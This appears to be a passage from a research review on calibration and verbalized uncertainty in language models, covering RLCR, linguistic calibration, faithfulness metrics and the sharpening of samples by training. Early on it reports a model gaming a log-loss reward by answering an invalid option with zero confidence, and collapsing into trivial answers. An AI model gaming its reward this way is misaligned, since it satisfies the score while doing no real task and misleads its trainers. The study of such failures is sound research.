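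A small experiment confirmed the prediction. The model received up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer −1, an invalid option, with zero confidence. Under the log version it gave that answer almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect. Under the squared-error version, its accuracy was 34.4 per cent and its calibration error was 0.02.

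The main experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares several kinds of training.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other test sets: accuracy | Six other test sets: calibration error |
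|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| RLCR with log loss | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Right-or-wrong, then calibration reward on the whole response | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Right-or-wrong, then calibration reward on the confidence part only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |

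RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The log version did not collapse there, possibly because many HotpotQA answers have a probability above 0.65, where honesty earns a higher reward than a deliberate error. Damani and colleagues think that collapse depends on the data and the size of the model. Training on calibration alone collapsed into empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

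A model can have low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, RLCR's stated confidence is higher for the right one 69 per cent of the time. For the model that learned calibration only on the confidence part, the figure is 53 per cent, barely better than chance. That model mostly learned to state a confidence close to its average accuracy.

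RLCR also transfers imperfectly. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the model was right 91 per cent of the time but had a calibration error of 0.30. On unfamiliar tasks, the confidences it gave to incompatible answers often added up to more than 100 per cent. For example, such a model might answer "10" with 60 per cent confidence, then answer the same question "20" with 55 per cent confidence.

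A model also generates a stated probability as text, so the choice between mode and mean arises again. If a model would write "40%" with probability 0.6 and "90%" with probability 0.4, greedy decoding gives 40 per cent, but the mean is 60 per cent. In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, Soru and Marshall (2025) used this mean to forecast news events with GPT-4o. On 72 test forecasts, their system had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o on its own and 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. The system also searched the news and applied a correction fitted to other forecasts, so the mean may account for only part of the improvement.

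### Wording judged by what a reader learns

Most hedges are words rather than numbers, and a paragraph may contain a dozen. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge such wording by its effect on readers. They call a text calibrated if someone who relies on it makes calibrated forecasts about related questions. By this definition, "I'm fairly sure" is as good as "75 per cent" if it leads readers to equally calibrated forecasts.

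They trained Llama 2 7B in two steps, fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. For the fine-tuning data, they sampled many paragraphs on each topic from the model and had another model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90 per cent of the paragraphs named one band and 5 per cent another, the merged paragraph would express much more confidence in the first. During reinforcement learning, a simulated reader used each new paragraph to forecast the answer to a trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer, with a KL penalty.

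Band and colleagues can safely use log loss because they score the reader's forecast on a question that someone other than the model has set. Log loss fails in RLCR because the model chooses what is scored, so it can pick a statement that is certain to be false and get the best possible score by giving it zero probability. In Band and colleagues' method, if a paragraph about the crowd leads the reader to the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected loss is 1.08, and any other forecast has a higher expected loss. A paragraph that said only "not 26" would give the reader no basis for a forecast.

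People and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from paragraphs by models trained only for factual accuracy, and the forecasts were at least as accurate. The improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, neither of which was part of the training. Calibration was comparable to that of GPT-4, a model with far more factual knowledge.

The biographies also show the limits of good hedging. In one, about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model wrote that it was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". He was born in South Africa, so both options were wrong. Some of the gain in accuracy in the biographies came from vaguer claims, which are more often true.

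Adding reinforcement learning significantly improved both calibration and accuracy over the first step alone. The first step matched the wording to the model's own samples, while reinforcement learning compared it with correct answers. Matching the samples had therefore left errors that only outside information could correct. In later work, Damani and colleagues train stated confidence against correctness, while other researchers compare a model's words with its own repeated answers.

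### Wording judged by the model's repeated answers

The usual measure of how well a model's wording matches its confidence comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They ask a model a question, then sample 20 more answers. The model's confidence is the share of those answers that don't contradict the first. Another language model estimates decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the claim judging only from its wording. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between confidence and decisiveness. If a model answers without hedging that there were 10 people, but gives another number in 60 per cent of its samples, it scores 0.4.

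The researchers averaged the scores so that each level of confidence counted equally, which gives a model that always sounds certain a score of about 0.5. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because they almost never hedged. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra achieved on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things. The hedges corresponded only weakly to the variation in the samples. Models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent answers without hedging.

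Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions. They added a phrase to each answer to match how many of the other nine agreed with it, then fine-tuned the model on the reworded answers. The data kept every sampled answer and changed only its wording, so the training taught the model to hedge without changing how often it gave each answer. For Olmo 2 13B, faithfulness on PopQA rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while accuracy fell from 23.6 to 21.9 per cent.

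The resulting sentences can be odd. Eikema and colleagues took their phrases from research on how people interpret words for probability, and used "somewhat doubtful" for confidence between 0.3 and 0.4. The forecaster's best answer would become "It is somewhat doubtful that there were 10 people". The trained model, when asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, replied that it was unlikely to have been Bryan Elsley. On 932 test questions, it described 34 per cent of its answers as impossible and 20 per cent as almost impossible. These hedges match the samples, but a user who asked for a name would probably not recognise them as best guesses. "Bryan Elsley is my best guess, but he is probably wrong" would express the same confidence more clearly.

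A single answer with a hedge still leaves out the alternatives. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, therefore tested whether one text can summarise all of a model's answers. To compute their metric, SelfReflect, they take a new answer from the model, hide one word, and have a second model predict that word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two predictions should match. The metric scored a complete summary above one that left out some possibilities in 94 per cent of cases. Its scores matched human judgements almost as well as people's judgements matched each other.

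The study tested 16 models on factual questions. The table gives SelfReflect scores, multiplied by 1,000, for four of them. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Questions with the same answer every time | Greedy answer | Prompt for all possibilities | Same, after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
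| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

When the researchers simply asked for a summary, most of the larger models did worse than their greedy answers, and reasoning usually made the summaries less faithful. With reasoning, Qwen2.5 72B listed several possibilities on 36 per cent of all questions even though its samples agreed on one answer. On 46 per cent of all questions, its greedy answer gave only one possibility even though the samples disagreed. Models summarised well only when they could first read their samples. The true answer appeared in 76 per cent of these summaries, compared with 71 per cent of greedy answers, but the summaries were about twice as long and so had more chance of including it.

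### Requests that change the answer

Asking for a more detailed hedge can also make the estimate worse. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, studied prompts that ask for five weighted estimates of a probability. In one example, a model's single estimate of the chance that a birdwatcher drove long-haul trucks was 2 per cent. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 per cent, with a weighted mean of 1.925 per cent.

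Jhang compared prompts with and without a request for weights, on problems whose correct probability follows from figures in the prompt, to separate the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. The request raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Weighting the five estimates instead of taking a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points. The increase therefore came from the model producing different estimates when asked for weights. Prompting the model for a short calculation brought the error close to its minimum.

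These weights apply to estimates of one probability, while those in the crowd example apply to different crowd sizes, so the result doesn't show that every weighted list is unreliable. But it does show that a stated distribution may differ from whatever produced the answer the model would have given without the request. The same may be true of the probabilities stated in verbalized sampling, the request for several jokes with probabilities.

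Repeating the request doesn't show whether the stated probabilities are accurate either. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models for the probabilities that a traveller would choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's favourites settled quickly over repeated requests. But Llama models of different sizes named the same five favourites in fewer than 13 per cent of cases. Their answers differed from each other more than any one model's answers did when the traveller or the wording changed. At most one of these distributions can match how people really travel.

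### Samples that training has already sharpened

A more basic problem with the faithfulness tests is that they use a tuned model's samples as the standard, when tuning may already have concentrated those samples on one answer. Suppose a base model answers "10" in 40 per cent of its samples, and "10" is right for 40 per cent of such questions. After reinforcement learning, the model answers "10" in 98 per cent of its samples, though it has learned nothing new about crowds. The table shows how two replies would score.

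| Reply | Faithfulness to the base model's samples | Faithfulness to the tuned model's samples | Expected RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly 10" | 0.40 | 0.98 | −0.20 |
| "10, with 40 per cent confidence" | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The overconfident reply is almost perfectly faithful to the tuned samples, but the accurate one is not. Fine-tuning on those samples would teach the model to say "certainly". Eikema and colleagues started from Olmo 2 and Tulu 3 models that had already undergone preference training. They acknowledge that a faithful hedge can still mislead if the underlying distribution is misinformed or overconfident.

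How much this matters depends on the question. The tuned Olmo model's answers to questions about obscure people still varied widely, which is why it learned to call so many of them impossible, and its samples do show its uncertainty there. The problem is worse when a model repeats one wrong answer, as Yang found after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In the SelfReflect tests, the share of questions on which Gemma 3 always gave the same answer rose from 26 per cent for the smallest version to 71 per cent for the largest. Larger models are more accurate, so some of that consistency is justified, but the samples alone can't show how much.

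Sampling from the base model instead would avoid the sharpening, and base models are often better calibrated. But their samples also reflect how people write, as the preference for "heads" showed. Agreement with a base model is therefore evidence of what the training text contained, and only indirectly of what is true.

### Which distribution an honest hedge should report

Yona and colleagues call the variation between samples the model's intrinsic uncertainty, and Eikema and colleagues call the distribution of samples its beliefs. On this view, a hedge is honest if it matches how much the model's answers vary between samples. A tuned model that always answers "10" and calls it certain is honest by this standard but mistaken, and it needs better training on facts rather than different wording.

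Wagner and Abend argue that a model's probability of producing an answer shows which answer is best, while its hedge should show how likely that answer is to be right. They therefore don't think a gap between the two is enough to conclude that models convey uncertainty badly. For the same reason, they don't regard a tuned model's extreme probabilities as damage.

In their view, the honest reply about the crowd is "10, with 40 per cent confidence", even if the model never gives any number but 10. They regard explicit statements of probability as the only common use of language models in which the goal is to match the probabilities of real events. They accept that the stated numbers may not add up to 1, that the order of the options can affect them, and that complex distributions are hard to put into words.

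Their argument shows what a stated probability should mean, but not that a tuned model still has the information to state one. The HotpotQA experiments suggest that it keeps some of that information. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, the model gave its answers token probabilities that were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36. Yet when one right answer was paired with one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability in 72 per cent of pairs, slightly better than the result for RLCR's stated confidence. On the other test sets the figure was 60 per cent, compared with 68 for RLCR. Training had distorted the scale of the probabilities more than their order. A tuned model's outputs can therefore contain evidence of its uncertainty even when they don't state it accurately.

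Eikema and colleagues reasonably object to using correctness as the standard. Calibration is measured over many answers, so a model can be well calibrated even if its stated confidence carries no information about the question at hand. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward had a calibration error of only 0.09, much lower than RLCR's, because it always gave a confidence of 85 to 100 per cent and happened to be right 91 per cent of the time. Its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If correctness is the standard, an honest hedge must therefore also vary with the model's chance of being right.

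For a user deciding how many chairs to put out, the chance that the answer is right matters more than how often the model would repeat it. Repeated answers are still useful when nobody can check whether they are right, as long as the user treats agreement between them as weak evidence.

When a question has no right answer, correctness can't determine what a model should report. If a model says it is "60 per cent in favour" of banning cars from city centres, the figure can only be compared with the model's own samples, and training may have made 98 per cent of those favour the ban. If the model instead says "about 60 per cent of people would say yes", a survey can test the claim.
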